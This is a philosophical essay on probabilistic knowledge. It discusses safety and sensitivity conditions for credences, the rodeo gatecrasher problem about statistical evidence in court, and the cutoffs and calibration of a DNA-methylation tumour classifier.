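Knowledge may also require safety. On the usual test, a belief is safe if there is no close world where the person holds it and it is false. A world here is a complete way things could have been. This test is easy to apply to a belief such as "it is noon", but harder to apply to Rosa's credence, because a set of probability spaces sorts states of information, not worlds.

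In the passage MacFarlane quotes, Moss proposes that "it is 0.6 likely that Jones smokes" is true at a world if and only if that world is 0.6 likely to be one where Jones smokes. This condition is itself probabilistic, so accepting it means having a credence about that world. By this test, "heads is 0.5 likely" is true at a close world if that world is 0.5 likely to be one where the coin landed heads.

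A sceptic can use this to argue that Rosa's 0.5 credence in heads isn't knowledge. However the coin landed, it could easily have landed tails, so there is a close world where it did. That world isn't 0.5 likely to be a heads world, since the sceptic has described it as a tails world. Rosa has the same credence there, so her credence isn't safe.

Moss answers that how likely something is can depend on how one describes it. Suppose a television presenter has named last night's winning ticket, number 23433, "Winner". For someone who missed the draw, it is very unlikely that ticket 23433 won but not that Winner won, although these are the same ticket. Similarly, the close world where the coin landed tails may also be the world where Rosa flipped it a little harder. Described in the second way, it is 0.5 likely to be a heads world, and her credence passes. Whether she knows therefore depends on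 how one thinks about the close worlds.

MacFarlane objects that this concedes too much to the sceptic. Someone with a lottery ticket might be told that she doesn't know it probably lost, because it could easily have won, and then it wouldn't have been true that it probably lost. She can reply that she bought the ticket because she pictured that possibility, and that she has known all along that the ticket was probably a loser. Her reply seems right, because vividly picturing a win should not destroy her knowledge of how unlikely it was.

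Pavese gives a deflationary reading of the same conditions, on which for it to be true that rain is likely is just for rain to be likely. A belief that rain is likely is safe if one wouldn't easily have believed it when rain wasn't likely. This is a natural way to talk, and it fits the case of the two people with the biased coin. The one who relied on the expert could easily have believed that heads was 0.8 likely when it wasn't. Rosa couldn't easily have made that mistake, since her tests would have exposed a biased coin.

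But the gloss leaves open whether heads is still 0.5 likely in a close case where the coin landed tails, and the sceptic's argument depends on the answer. In practice, people seem to decide by looking at the set-up (the coin, the toss, what Rosa could see) and ignoring the result. If that is the rule, it is what defeats the sceptic, and it needs its own defence.

#### The problem of partitions

Moss's treatment of words such as "or", "if" and "probably" also uses a partition, a set of possible answers to some question. MacFarlane tests it with the sentence "If it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it probably landed on an odd number", said of a fair die that nobody has looked at. If the question is whether the die landed low or high, the answer "low" leaves a 2/3 probability of an odd number, so the sentence is fine. If the question is which face came up, one answer is 2, which is low and certainly even,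 so one should reject the sentence. MacFarlane finds it hard to hear the second reading at all, and thinks that anyone who insisted on it would sound like a sophist. Easwaran likes the theory better, but still says its most troubling open problem is how the partition is set.

Partitions also complicate truth at a world. For example, "The president will be Trump or will probably be Clinton" is understood relative to the question of which party will win. To ask whether it is true at a world w, one has to turn it into a claim about w, which changes the question to which party wins *in w*, a different partition. Moss gives no rule for getting from one partition to the other, and MacFarlane isn't sure that there is one, though he allows that he may have missed something. Rosa's belief contains no "or" or "if", so the objection is probably a smaller problem for her than for the general theory.

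#### Safety for free

MacFarlane models these contents as sets of pairs, each consisting of a world and a state of information. If we hold Rosa's information fixed and change the world, heads is still 0.5 likely, even at worlds where the coin landed tails. Her belief is therefore true in every close case, which makes it trivially safe. MacFarlane thinks this is harmless, because true mathematical beliefs are trivially safe too and nobody concludes that there is no mathematical knowledge. Safety was only supposed to be necessary for knowledge, so something else has to rule out luck. He suggests that Moss could admit that safety makes no sense for probabilistic contents and look for another condition.

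The comparison with mathematics also suggests that the condition might apply to every answer the method could have given, not just the one it gave. A pupil who gets 7 × 8 = 56 by guessing holds a belief that couldn't have been false, but her guess could easily have produced a different, false answer. Similarly, the expert's guess could have led to 0.8, whereas Rosa's testing would have led her to 0.5 in all the close cases. The condition would therefore separate lucky credences from the rest even if each true probabilistic belief is safe taken singly.

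The driver at the fork needed none of this, since the epistemic probability her belief was about could itself have been slightly lower.

#### Sensitivity and ability

The matching sensitivity condition is that Rosa would not have had a credence of 0.5 if heads had not been 0.5 likely. Whether she meets it depends on why heads would not have been 0.5 likely. If the reason is that the coin landed tails, she fails, because with her hand over the coin she would have had the same credence. If the reason is that the coin was biased, she passes, because she would have found the bias. She also passes if the reason is that she had glimpsed the coin.

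Someone who takes a coin from his pocket and assumes that it is fair does worse on sensitivity, because he would still have had a credence of 0.5 if the coin had been biased. If biased coins are rare enough, though, his credence is safe, and he seems to know that heads is 0.5 likely. His credence is then like people's belief that they are not brains in vats, which is also safe but not sensitive. On MacFarlane's model, heads is 0.5 likely in every case once the information is held fixed, so sensitivity is as trivial as safety. The person who trusted the expert fails on any reading that takes the coin's actual bias into account, since the expert would have made up the same number whatever the bias.

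Another way to exclude luck is to look at the thinker instead of the close cases. Konek (2016), in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, counts a credence as probabilistic knowledge only if its accuracy is due to the person's cognitive ability. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Rosa's credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whichever way the coin landed. A credence of 0.9 in heads would have an inaccuracy of 0.01 for heads and 0.81 for tails, an average of 0.41 for a fair coin.

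A reckless guesser can be more accurate than Rosa on a given toss, but only because of how the coin fell. Rosa chose her number by testing, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how the coin fell. An ability condition gives the right result here without requiring anyone to say what is likely in a tails world. But its defenders have to explain why a credence that is only moderately accurate is accurate enough to be knowledge.

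### Acting on a credence that one knows

Pettigrew sets out two norms that Moss bases on her thesis. Under the norm for reasons, a credence can give someone a reason for a choice only if it is knowledge. Under the norm for decisions, a person should treat the strongest probabilistic content she knows, which is a set of probability functions, as if it were her imprecise credence. She may then choose any option that the correct decision theory for imprecise credences allows.

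Suppose a treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial, while the other 2% got much worse. A doctor's credence that it will cure her patient is 0.98, well above the cutoff of 0.9 for giving it. But the patient also belongs to narrower groups, such as people of his age, in which the cure rate may be quite different. According to Moss, a decider who can't rule out relevant alternatives of this kind doesn't know the probability, much as someone who sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones doesn't know that it's real. Which alternatives are relevant depends partly on the stakes. When little is at stake, as in a choice between Vegemite and Marmite, none of them are, and other people's ratings are enough.

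So the doctor may know only that the probability of a cure is between, say, 0.85 and 0.98. On a liberal theory, an option is permissible if at least one value in the range favours it, so she may treat the patient or not. On a conservative theory, an option is permissible only if every value favours it, so she may do neither. If the range she knew were 0.92 to 0.98, treating would be the only permissible option on both theories. The norm applies the cutoff to what the decider knows about the probability, and her own figure of 0.98 gets no special weight. Rosa's coin is an easier case because, after all her tests, there is no narrower group of tosses to consider.

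Pettigrew agrees that something is wrong with copying a credence straight from a statistic, but he thinks the problem is a lack of justification. If he sees one of two identical twins in a supermarket, knows that he can't tell them apart, and believes that it is Craig, his belief is unjustified as well as short of knowledge. The driver among the fake barns is different because she has never heard of them. The doctor is like Pettigrew in the supermarket, because she knows that cure rates vary with age.

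She can include that doubt in her credence. If she thinks the rate for patients of this age is equally likely to be 98% or 80%, her credence should be 0.89, and the treatment no longer clears the cutoff. She has not ruled anything out, but many Bayesians hold that nobody ever completely rules out a possibility and can only give it a low credence. Her revised credence is justified, and Pettigrew thinks a decision requires nothing more.

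Moss could answer that knowledge demands more, because some other factor that the doctor has never considered might change the rate. Pettigrew replies that this asks too much. With enough at stake, nobody would know that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50% likely, because nobody knows all the causes involved. He also doesn't think that probabilistic knowledge works as an ideal to aim at. Suppose someone justifiably believes, without knowing it, that rain is at least 50% likely. She could look for evidence that would turn this belief into knowledge, or for evidence that would justify believing that rain is at least 90% likely. It isn't obvious that she should prefer the knowledge.

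He adds that the norm may not change what people are allowed to do. Suppose the credences that the doctor could justifiably adopt are exactly those in the range she knows. Orthodox decision theory lets her adopt any of them and act on it. Moss's norm with a liberal theory lets her take any action that is permissible on at least one of them, so it permits the same actions.

That holds only where the justified range and the known range coincide, which Pettigrew claims for many cases but not all. The ranges differ for the person who trusted the expert. Her credence of 0.6 is justified but isn't knowledge, so under Moss's norm she can't use it as a reason for taking the bet, though ordinary decision theory allows her to. She hasn't been careless, so a defender of the norm must again say that she has an excuse. The norm differs most from ordinary decision theory in cases where the decider can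 least easily tell that she is breaking it.

Knowledge may still help explain what people achieve. Pavese argues that a good explanation of an action should also hold in similar situations. In her version of an example by John Gibbons, Cindy wrongly believes that someone has rigged a lottery in her favour. She buys the ticket she is handed, and it wins. Her belief that it would win was true and even justified, but she didn't win intentionally, which Pavese attributes to her lack of knowledge. Probabilistic knowledge would extend this kind of explanation to people who are unsure of success. The bettor who knows that the coin is 0.6 likely to land heads would choose well across a range of similar bets, while the bettor with the expert's number would do so only as long as the expert's guesses happened to be good.

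On Moss's account, the norm can also apply to deciders who lack the concept of probability. Dorothy Edgington objected that believing a probabilistic content seems to require more self-consciousness and more concepts than a dog has. In *Replies to Edgington, Pavese, and Campbell-Moore and Konek*, Moss (2020) answers with the example of a dog, Fido, who sits near the children at dinner because he thinks they are more likely than the adults to drop food. Philosophers represent the belief that Jones smokes by a set of possible worlds, but they do not infer that having this belief requires the concept of a possible world. By the same reasoning, Fido can believe a probabilistic content without the concept of probability.

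This answers Schiffer's worry about animals better than Buchanan and Dogramaci can, but it leaves open whether Fido's credence is knowledge. If the stakes determine which alternatives he has to rule out, he is in a good position to know, because at worst he sits in the wrong place.

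## Finding a spectator liable on a statistic alone

A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and the organisers have established that 600 of them climbed over the fence without paying. They sue one spectator, Elwood, for the entrance fee. There were no tickets, nobody saw how Elwood got in, and the court knows nothing else about him. A civil claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, so the cutoff is just over 0.5. It seems wrong to find Elwood liable, even though the court's credence that he climbed the fence should be 0.6, which is apparently enough for the claim to succeed.

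MacFarlane uses this version to introduce Moss's view. The original is from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), where 499 of 1,000 spectators had paid, so the probability that any one of them had not paid was 0.501. Cohen thought it plainly unjust for a man to lose his case when there was a 0.499 probability that he had paid. He added that if the organisers can win against one spectator, they can win against all of them, and collect 1,000 fees although 499 people have already paid.

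Judges have had similar doubts. In 1902 a Maine court required "evidence other than a majority of chances", and *Legal evidence and knowledge* starts from that ruling. Cohen quotes a Massachusetts judge who said in 1940 that a court may not find that an undescribed new car is coloured just because coloured cars outnumber black ones among that year's models. The judge wanted the evidence to produce actual belief, and Williamson similarly distinguishes outright belief from high credence.

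### Four hundred errors or six hundred

Suppose the fee is $10. If the court finds every spectator liable, it wrongly takes a total of $4,000 from the 400 who paid. If it finds no one liable, it wrongly clears the 600 who climbed in and leaves the organisers $6,000 short.

The court could avoid the excess fees in Cohen's example by finding against 600 people chosen at random, so that the organisers recover exactly the missing $6,000. But on average 240 of those 600 would have paid, and 240 of the 400 let off would have climbed, which makes 480 errors. Finding against all 1,000 looks the most absurd, but it makes the fewest errors, 400.

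The cost formula puts the cutoff above 0.6 if wrongly charging a spectator is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly refusing the organisers. However, a crowd in which a smaller share had bought tickets would clear the higher cutoff and seem no better as evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which only ten of a thousand people bought tickets, and it still seems inappropriate to find against one of the thousand on that basis alone. A higher cutoff would also exclude evidence that courts readily use.

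### A guard who is right six times in ten

Enoch and colleagues compare two cases in which a bus causes harm. In the first, an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and courts readily accept her testimony. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically will not rely on that statistic.

Suppose a guard at the rodeo watched the fence in bad light and testifies that Elwood climbed it. She is right 60% of the time, both about people who climbed and about people who paid. The court doesn't know how many people climbed, so it starts from even odds, and her testimony raises its credence to 0.6. If she testified about all 1,000 spectators and the court followed her each time, it would wrongly clear 240 of the 600 climbers and wrongly find 160 of the 400 payers liable. Relying on the statistic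 alone would produce the same total of 400 errors.

Cohen's complaint about the man who loses despite a high probability of having paid therefore also applies to a verdict based on the guard's word. Cohen thinks lawyers go wrong by using a notion of probability on which the chances for and against always add up to 1, as if the two sides were dividing a fixed amount of merit. He prefers a notion of case-strength on which one side's case can improve while the other's stays the same. A court could then call the organisers' case weak without calling Elwood's strong. But this notion needs an explanation of why the guard's word makes a stronger case than the count does.

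Most later diagnoses look for a fault in the quality of the evidence. Ross lists several, including failures of sensitivity, safety and knowledge, and notes that most defenders of these diagnoses treat civil and criminal cases alike.

### Whether the verdict depends on what Elwood did

Enoch and colleagues start with a weakened version of sensitivity, on which a belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They motivate this with a lottery. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a ticket lost knows that it lost, while someone who knows only the odds does not, although each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed a different result, but the odds would have been the same.

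The count at the rodeo resembles the odds. If Elwood had paid, most of the crowd would still have climbed in, and a court relying on the count would still have found against him. If the court had relied on the guard's testimony instead, and Elwood had paid, she would probably have said so and he would have won.

The guard passes the test narrowly, and only because it includes the word "probably", since she would wrongly accuse a paying Elwood 40% of the time. Under the statistic, he would be held liable every time. This explains how two equally accurate methods can treat people so differently. All 400 of the statistic's errors fall on payers, compared with 160 of the guard's, but the statistic also catches every climber.

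Sensitivity also helps explain why courts treat DNA evidence more favourably than other statistical evidence. If a suspect had not left the blood at the scene, his DNA would most probably not have matched it. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, count this as an advantage over the rival accounts. An account that objected to all statistical evidence would have to reject the DNA match as well as the count of spectators.

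### The crowd's conduct and Elwood's

The court's credence does track the proportion of the crowd that climbed, though not whether Elwood was one of the climbers. If only 30% had climbed, the credence would have been 0.3, and Elwood would have won. Like Rosa's belief about her covered coin, the belief that he is 0.6 likely to have climbed can look well founded or lucky, depending on whether one asks about the proportion or about Elwood himself.

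A cutoff rule uses only the number, so sensitivity to the proportion is enough to apply it properly. It is also enough for many decisions. Organisers deciding whether to build a higher fence need to know how many people climbed, but not who. Even a decision about one person may require only the proportion. The doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients would have given it to her patient even if he was going to be one of the other 2%, and if the trial represents patients like him, few people would blame her. Enoch and colleagues similarly find nothing irrational in avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, whether or not today's sandwich is bad.

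A verdict is different because it holds Elwood responsible for something he did. If the verdict would have been the same whatever he did, it is hard to see how it responds to his conduct. So a gated decision needs to be sensitive to the individual when it is meant to respond to what that person did, but often doesn't need to be when it is meant to produce good results on average.

Cohen's figures raise a problem for this answer. Suppose the man the organisers sue is one of the 501 who didn't pay. If he had paid, 500 people would have paid and 500 would not. The probability that he hadn't paid would then have been exactly 0.5, and liability requires more than 0.5, so he would have won. The verdict against him is therefore sensitive to his conduct, but it seems no fairer than the verdict against Elwood, who would have lost even if he had paid, because the probability would only have fallen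 from 0.6 to 0.599.

Enoch and Spectre discuss a related case in which the defendant is so popular that many others climb because he does. If he had paid, far fewer people would have climbed, and the statistic might not have been strong enough to find him liable. They reply that if the court knows about his influence, the number of climbers is direct evidence against him. If the court doesn't know, they say, one should hold that number fixed when asking what would have happened had he paid.

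The first part of this reply doesn't carry over to Cohen's man. The court knows exactly how much he influenced the count (by one), and the count is still poor evidence about him. One could hold the count fixed for him too, but this needs some justification beyond giving the right answer. It may be better to ask how far the credence would have moved. If the guard had said that Elwood paid, the court's credence would have been 0.4 instead of 0.6, whereas if Cohen's man had paid, its credence about him would have moved by only 0.001. Sensitivity then comes in degrees, and a verdict that flips only because the credence was already next to the cutoff is not very sensitive.

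### Deduction, arithmetic and a rubbish chute

Philosophers have found many counterexamples to the idea that knowledge requires sensitivity. In one from Ernest Sosa, a man drops a rubbish bag down a chute and later believes it is in the basement. He seems to know this, even though he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down. Enoch and Spectre point out that his belief is insensitive only if we hold fixed that he dropped the bag. Otherwise, the nearest situation in which the bag isn't in the basement may be one where he never dropped it, and then he wouldn't believe it was there. They admit that either choice needs justifying, which is the same difficulty that arose with the count.

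Deduction causes another problem for requiring sensitivity. Suppose the court believes the guard's statement and concludes that Elwood climbed. It can then deduce that the guard wasn't mistaken. But if she had been mistaken, the court would still have believed that she wasn't, so this belief is insensitive. If sensitivity were necessary for knowledge, the court could know that Elwood climbed and that the guard said so, but not that the guard was right.

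Beliefs in necessary truths pass the sensitivity test as trivially as they pass the safety test. On the usual treatment of impossible suppositions, a juror who tossed a coin and correctly guessed that 600 is more than half of 1,000 would have a sensitive belief.

Enoch and colleagues avoid most of this by claiming only that sensitivity is one good feature of a belief, other things being equal, and not that all knowledge has it. This is reasonable, and courts rarely need to worry about whether arithmetic could have been false. But it also weakens the diagnosis, because if sensitivity is just one merit among several, the statistic's lack of it shows that the guard is better evidence but doesn't yet show that the statistic is too poor to support a verdict.

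### Whether the verdict could easily have been wrong

On a safety account, the verdict is flawed because the court could easily have been wrong. *Legal evidence and knowledge* presents this as one reason why bare statistics can't give a court knowledge. The same reasoning would have led the court to find any of the 400 paying spectators liable.

Whether the court's belief about Elwood is safe depends on what counts as reasoning in the same way. If he has never paid for anything in his life, there may be no close situation in which he paid for the rodeo. The belief that *he* climbed would then be safe, although the court knows nothing about his habits. To count it as unsafe, a safety theorist has to include the false beliefs that the court could easily have formed about other spectators.

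The guard is a bigger problem for the safety requirement, which rules out evidence that courts accept along with the evidence they reject. Enoch and Spectre observe that if a witness is only 70% reliable, there are close situations in which she is mistaken and the court believes her. A finding based on her word is therefore unsafe, and even less safe if she is only 60% reliable. They consider whether her testimony might at least give the court knowledge that the defendant is *probably* liable, but the statistic seems able to provide that too.

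A safety theorist might answer that 60% is an average over good and bad views of the fence. If the guard saw Elwood clearly, she may not have been at any real risk of error about him. That could distinguish some findings based on her word from those based on the count. But the court doesn't know how clearly she saw him. If it knew she had seen him clearly, its credence would be higher than 0.6, and the two kinds of evidence would no longer be equally strong.

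Martin Smith proposes a different test, which is whether a mistake would need an explanation. If the guard wrongly identified Elwood, something must explain the error, such as the light or a similar hat, whereas a wrong finding based on the statistic needs no explanation, because everyone knew that 400 people had paid. The test does separate the two cases, but a spectator who paid and is still found liable is no better off when the mistake has an explanation. Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should particularly care about avoiding mistakes that need none.

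### The chance that Elwood is an exception

Moss agrees that the court's credence of 0.6 is justified. But according to MacFarlane, she objects that the court doesn't *know* that Elwood is 0.6 likely to have climbed, because it can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic about the crowd. The credence would then fail as a reason for the verdict, even though the standard requires only that he probably climbed.

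*The Reasonable and the Relevant* offers a related model of legal proof that uses no numbers. Evidence can make a claim more likely, but it can also address particular ways the claim might be false. The guard's testimony directly addresses the possibility that Elwood queued and paid, while the count does not.

But her testimony also raises the possibility that she mistook somebody else for Elwood, which is not far-fetched if she is only 60% reliable. Moss needs to explain why the court must rule out that Elwood is an exception but need not rule out that the guard is wrong. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on a moral norm, the rule of consideration. Under this rule, roughly, people should keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a generalisation about a group he belongs to. Smartt recommends rejecting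 the account.

The rule has obvious appeal in cases of racial profiling, and Smartt acknowledges that Moss's account promises to explain what is wrong with profiling. But the rule seems too narrow to explain the discomfort with statistics. Nobody owes moral consideration to an undescribed car, yet the Massachusetts judge still refused to find that it was coloured. The same goes for a lottery ticket. Enoch and colleagues argue that because the reluctance to rely on statistics extends well beyond the law, a full explanation of it should too.

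A moral rule must also allow the court to find Elwood liable on the guard's testimony. If the court owes it to Elwood to consider that he may be an exception, it presumably also owes it to him to consider that the guard may have confused him with someone else. Perhaps it can meet that duty by asking her how far away she stood and what he was wearing. The court cannot test a count of spectators with similar questions about Elwood. This defends the distinction better than the rule alone does, but it relies on the court being able to test the guard's evidence, and doing so would normally change the court's credence.

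Saying that the court lacks knowledge of the probability raises another problem. Suppose a clerk puts all 1,000 names in a drum and the organisers sue the person whose name is drawn. Before reading the name, the court can be as sure that this person is 0.6 likely to have climbed as Rosa is that her coin is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. It would still seem wrong to find against that person unseen. If Rosa's credence is knowledge, the court's should be too, so a lack of probabilistic knowledge can't be the whole problem. Moss could answer that the court loses this knowledge when it reads Elwood's name, because he belongs to narrower groups with unknown rates of climbing. That may be right, but a verdict against him would have been no more acceptable before the court read the name.

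### Whether a court should care about knowledge

Enoch and colleagues offer sensitivity as a diagnosis but deny that courts should value it for its own sake. They ask which of two criminal courts you would choose for your children. One convicts only when it has the right kind of evidence, such as evidence that supports knowledge. The other has less respectable methods but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They think choosing the first would be a fetish. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* takes up the same charge of "knowledge fetishism".

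The choice seems easy because the second court is better for innocent people. At the rodeo, the guard and the statistic make the same number of errors, but a child who pays has a 40% chance of losing if the court follows the guard and is certain to lose if it follows the statistic. A parent who expects her child to pay therefore has a good reason to prefer the guard, even if she doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. "Accuracy" can mean either the share of all verdicts that are right or the protection an innocent person gets, and two courts can be equal on the first measure but differ on the second.

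Enoch and colleagues argue that the law should care about its effect on behaviour. They adapt Chris Sanchirico's argument that character evidence gives people little reason to obey the law, because it is already fixed when they decide whether to break it. Suppose Elwood is outside the fence, where hundreds are already climbing. His choice can't noticeably change the statistic, so a court that relies on it alone will reach the same verdict whether he pays or climbs, and he may as well climb.

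Suppose that losing in court costs $100 and the fee is still $10. With the statistic, climbing costs him $100 and paying costs $110, and no increase in the penalty will make paying the cheaper choice. With the guard, climbing costs $60 on average, while paying costs $10 plus a 40% risk of losing $100, or $50 in all. So he should pay. (The guard deters him only because the penalty is more than $50. If losing cost just the $10 fee, he would climb.)

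This connects with sensitivity because Elwood's thought "if I don't climb, they won't punish me" becomes, after he has climbed, the court's thought "had he not climbed, we would not have punished him". A court that wants to give people a reason to obey therefore has to care about what it would have done if they had obeyed, whether or not it cares about knowledge. This also removes the trouble with arithmetic and deduction, because incentives have no effect on whether 600 is more than half of 1,000.

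The argument is weaker than it looks if the statistic is all the evidence there will ever be. A court that refuses to use it will find against nobody, so Elwood still saves $10 by climbing instead of paying, just as before. Rejecting the statistic helps only if it leads to better evidence, for instance by making the organisers issue tickets. Enoch and colleagues mention that a spectator might keep his ticket as proof, and a rule that demanded such proof could restore the incentive to pay. They also concede that Sanchirico's reasoning seems to apply to evidence about motive, which usually troubles people less. Incentives may therefore be a good reason for the legal rule even if they don't explain why people are uneasy about finding Elwood liable.

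### Whether the unease is a mistake

A Bayesian can accept the 400 errors as the best result available and conclude that the intuition is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the use of decision theory for standards of proof to articles by John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969. Ferdinand Schoeman was sympathetic to the view that the distinction is merely a product of cognitive bias. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy don't straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. Even *Legal evidence and knowledge*, after setting out the case for requiring knowledge, expresses doubt that legal proof requires it.

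The Bayesian can also explain the unease as an allowance for missing evidence. Real fences usually have people nearby who could see someone climb. If witnesses usually notice half of the climbers, then of the spectators whom nobody noticed, 300 climbed and 400 paid. The probability that an unnoticed spectator climbed is 300/700, or about 0.43, so Elwood should win. People who hear the story may be making this allowance even though the story rules it out. In ordinary cases, when a plaintiff offers only a percentage, people may suspect that there was no better evidence to find, and that absence is itself evidence against the claim.

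That plausibly explains some of the unease, but probably not all of it, because the unease remains when 99% of the crowd climbed. If witnesses notice half of the 990 climbers, 495 climbers and ten payers go unnoticed, so an unnoticed spectator is still 98% likely to have climbed. A better explanation is that a payer could have done nothing to avoid losing the case. The law required him to pay, he paid, and the court then treated him exactly as it would have treated a climber.

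Enoch and colleagues accept that their argument gives courts no reason to distrust statistics where the incentives are absent or outweighed by other practical considerations. They leave open how this applies to the bus case. If courts relied on market share, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every unidentified accident in the area, including the 30% or so that its rivals caused, and the rivals would have less reason to drive carefully. If courts refused to rely on it, no company would pay for any of these accidents. A pedestrian hit in the dark also could not have arranged for better evidence in advance, as the rodeo's organisers could have done by issuing tickets.

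## A classifier that rejects uncertain inputs

Unlike the count of spectators at the rodeo, which was not evidence about Elwood in particular, a machine classifier's score is based on the individual case, but the reason to trust that score is the classifier's record on other cases. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes the Heidelberg classifier, which helps pathologists identify tumours of the brain and spinal cord. The current version, 12.8, chooses among 184 subclasses, and its developers recommend a cutoff of 0.9.

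### From a tissue sample to an answer

The input is a tumour's pattern of DNA methylation, chemical marks that reflect the kind of cell the tumour grew from and the changes it has gone through since. A laboratory measures the marks and enters them into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each vote for a subclass. A further step turns the votes into calibrated scores, which *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* describes as predicted probabilities that add up to 1.

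Suppose a child's tumour scores 0.52 for one subclass of posterior fossa group A ependymoma, a tumour at the back of the brain. The other subclasses in that family score a total of 0.41, and everything else scores 0.07. Since a tumour can belong to only one subclass, the software adds the scores within the family and gets 0.93. The recommended cutoff applies to the family's total, and 0.93 passes it, so the pathologist learns the family but not the subclass. If the total had been 0.72, the classifier would have rejected the sample.

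A rejected sample still gives the pathologist some information. *DNA methylation profiling for molecular classification of neuroblastoma* uses "classify into" for scores of at least 0.9, "associate with" for scores from 0.3 up to 0.9, and "no match" for scores below 0.3. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* treats even an accepted answer only as evidence that a tumour resembles a reference class, which pathologists must combine with tissue appearance, protein staining and genetics to reach a diagnosis.

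Sill and colleagues chose 0.9 because it performed well overall in their tests and is easy to communicate. They also found the best cutoff for each subclass using Youden's index, which is the detection rate plus the share of other tumours correctly excluded, minus 1. The highest of these cutoffs was 0.77, so 0.9 is cautious. For the original version of the classifier, the best trade-off was at 0.84. *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors*, which describes a rival system, says that some cutoffs in use began as arbitrary choices but that clinical experience has supported them.

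None of these considerations involves the harm a wrong diagnosis does. Under the cost rule, 0.9 is the right cutoff if a wrong label is ten times as bad as no label. That can hardly be true of every mistake, since mistaking a dangerous tumour for a mild one does a different kind of harm from the reverse.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a system with a reject option performs at a cutoff t:

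coverage = cases scoring at least t ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers among cases scoring at least t ÷ cases scoring at least t.

Raising the cutoff lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers selective risk too, if answers with higher scores tend to be more accurate.

*Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* reports coverage at several cutoffs for an older version of the classifier, using 232 samples from needle biopsies of the brain. Coverage fell from 90.5% at a cutoff of 0.3 to about 62% at 0.84 and 56% at 0.9. Raising the cutoff from 0.84 to 0.9 left 13 more patients without an answer. For version 12.8, *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* reports that 135 of 163 children's tumours (82.8%) reached 0.9 at the family level. That figure leaves out 19 tumours that the classifier took for normal tissue. Counting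 them as unanswered lowers coverage to 74%.

Selective risk is harder to measure because someone has to know the right answers. *Clinical utility of sarcoma methylation classifiers in soft tissue sarcoma diagnosis* compares three sets of results for a sister classifier, which identifies sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue):

| Samples | Scoring 0.9 or above | Of those, matching the diagnosis by microscope |
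|---|---|---|
| First publication | 75% | 82% |
| Validation study | 55% | 83% |
| Later clinical study | 40% | 87.5% |

If the classifier was wrong in every mismatch, its selective risk was 18%, 17% and 12.5%. This would be a poor result, because predictions with calibrated scores of 0.9 or above should be right at least 90% of the time.

But diagnosis by microscope can also be wrong. In a Swedish study of 240 children's tumours, *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, the classifier's score reached a cutoff of 0.84 for 78% of the tumours, and 6% of the 240 had a label that conflicted with the original diagnosis. A neuropathologist re-examined the conflicting cases blind, and the results favoured the classifier. The selective risk was therefore about 7.7% (6% out of 78%) based on the original diagnoses, and apparently much lower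 based on the re-examination. However, only conflicting cases were re-examined, so any mistake that the classifier shared with the first pathologist would have gone unnoticed.

For some of the newest subclasses, there is almost no independent way to check the classifier's answer. Sill and colleagues grade the evidence for each subclass from a to d, and those at level d rest solely on clusters in methylation data. A classifier that assigns a tumour to such a subclass is correct if the tumour belongs to the cluster. That is a valid result, but it doesn't show that the classifier has identified a disease doctors can recognise in some other way.

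### One score for two groups

Calibration is the obvious evidence for whether a tumour that scores 0.93 is really at least 90% likely to belong to the family. Sill and colleagues split their 7,495 reference samples into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The classifier named the right subclass 95% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.028. The Brier score is based on squared differences, like the measure of inaccuracy for Rosa's credence, and lower is better. Sill and colleagues take this result as a sign of excellent calibration, but a classifier can also lower its Brier score just by getting better at telling tumours apart. Their plot of predicted against actual frequencies tests calibration more directly.

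Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score gives only the average accuracy across all samples with that score. In an invented example, half of the samples scoring 0.90 come from untreated tumours, and the classifier gets 99% of these right. The other half come from tumours that have had radiotherapy, and it gets 81% of these right. Overall it is right 90% of the time, as the score implies. With a cutoff of 0.85, the hospital accepts both groups, but it should reject the second because 81% is below the cutoff.

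The epistemic probability for a treated tumour depends on what the decider knows. If neither the methylation pattern nor the patient's notes shows that the tumour was treated, the probability is 0.90 and the pathologist is right to accept the answer. If the notes mention radiotherapy and she knows the two success rates, it is 0.81 and she should reject the answer. The case is harder if the notes mention radiotherapy but nobody has compared the groups, because she then knows about the treatment but not that it matters. Unlike Amy with her prime number, she can't work out what this fact implies by thinking harder, so 0.90 may still be the best figure available to her.

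The classifier and the pathologist may also have different information. If radiotherapy leaves traces in the methylation pattern, the classifier could have told the groups apart, and its score of 0.90 fails to use information in its input. If radiotherapy leaves no traces, only someone who reads the notes can correct the score.

Calibration within groups would fix the problem in the example. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a demanding version, multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated within each of a large collection of groups that may overlap. A classifier that met this standard for treated and untreated tumours would score them 0.81 and 0.99, and the cutoff would sort them correctly.

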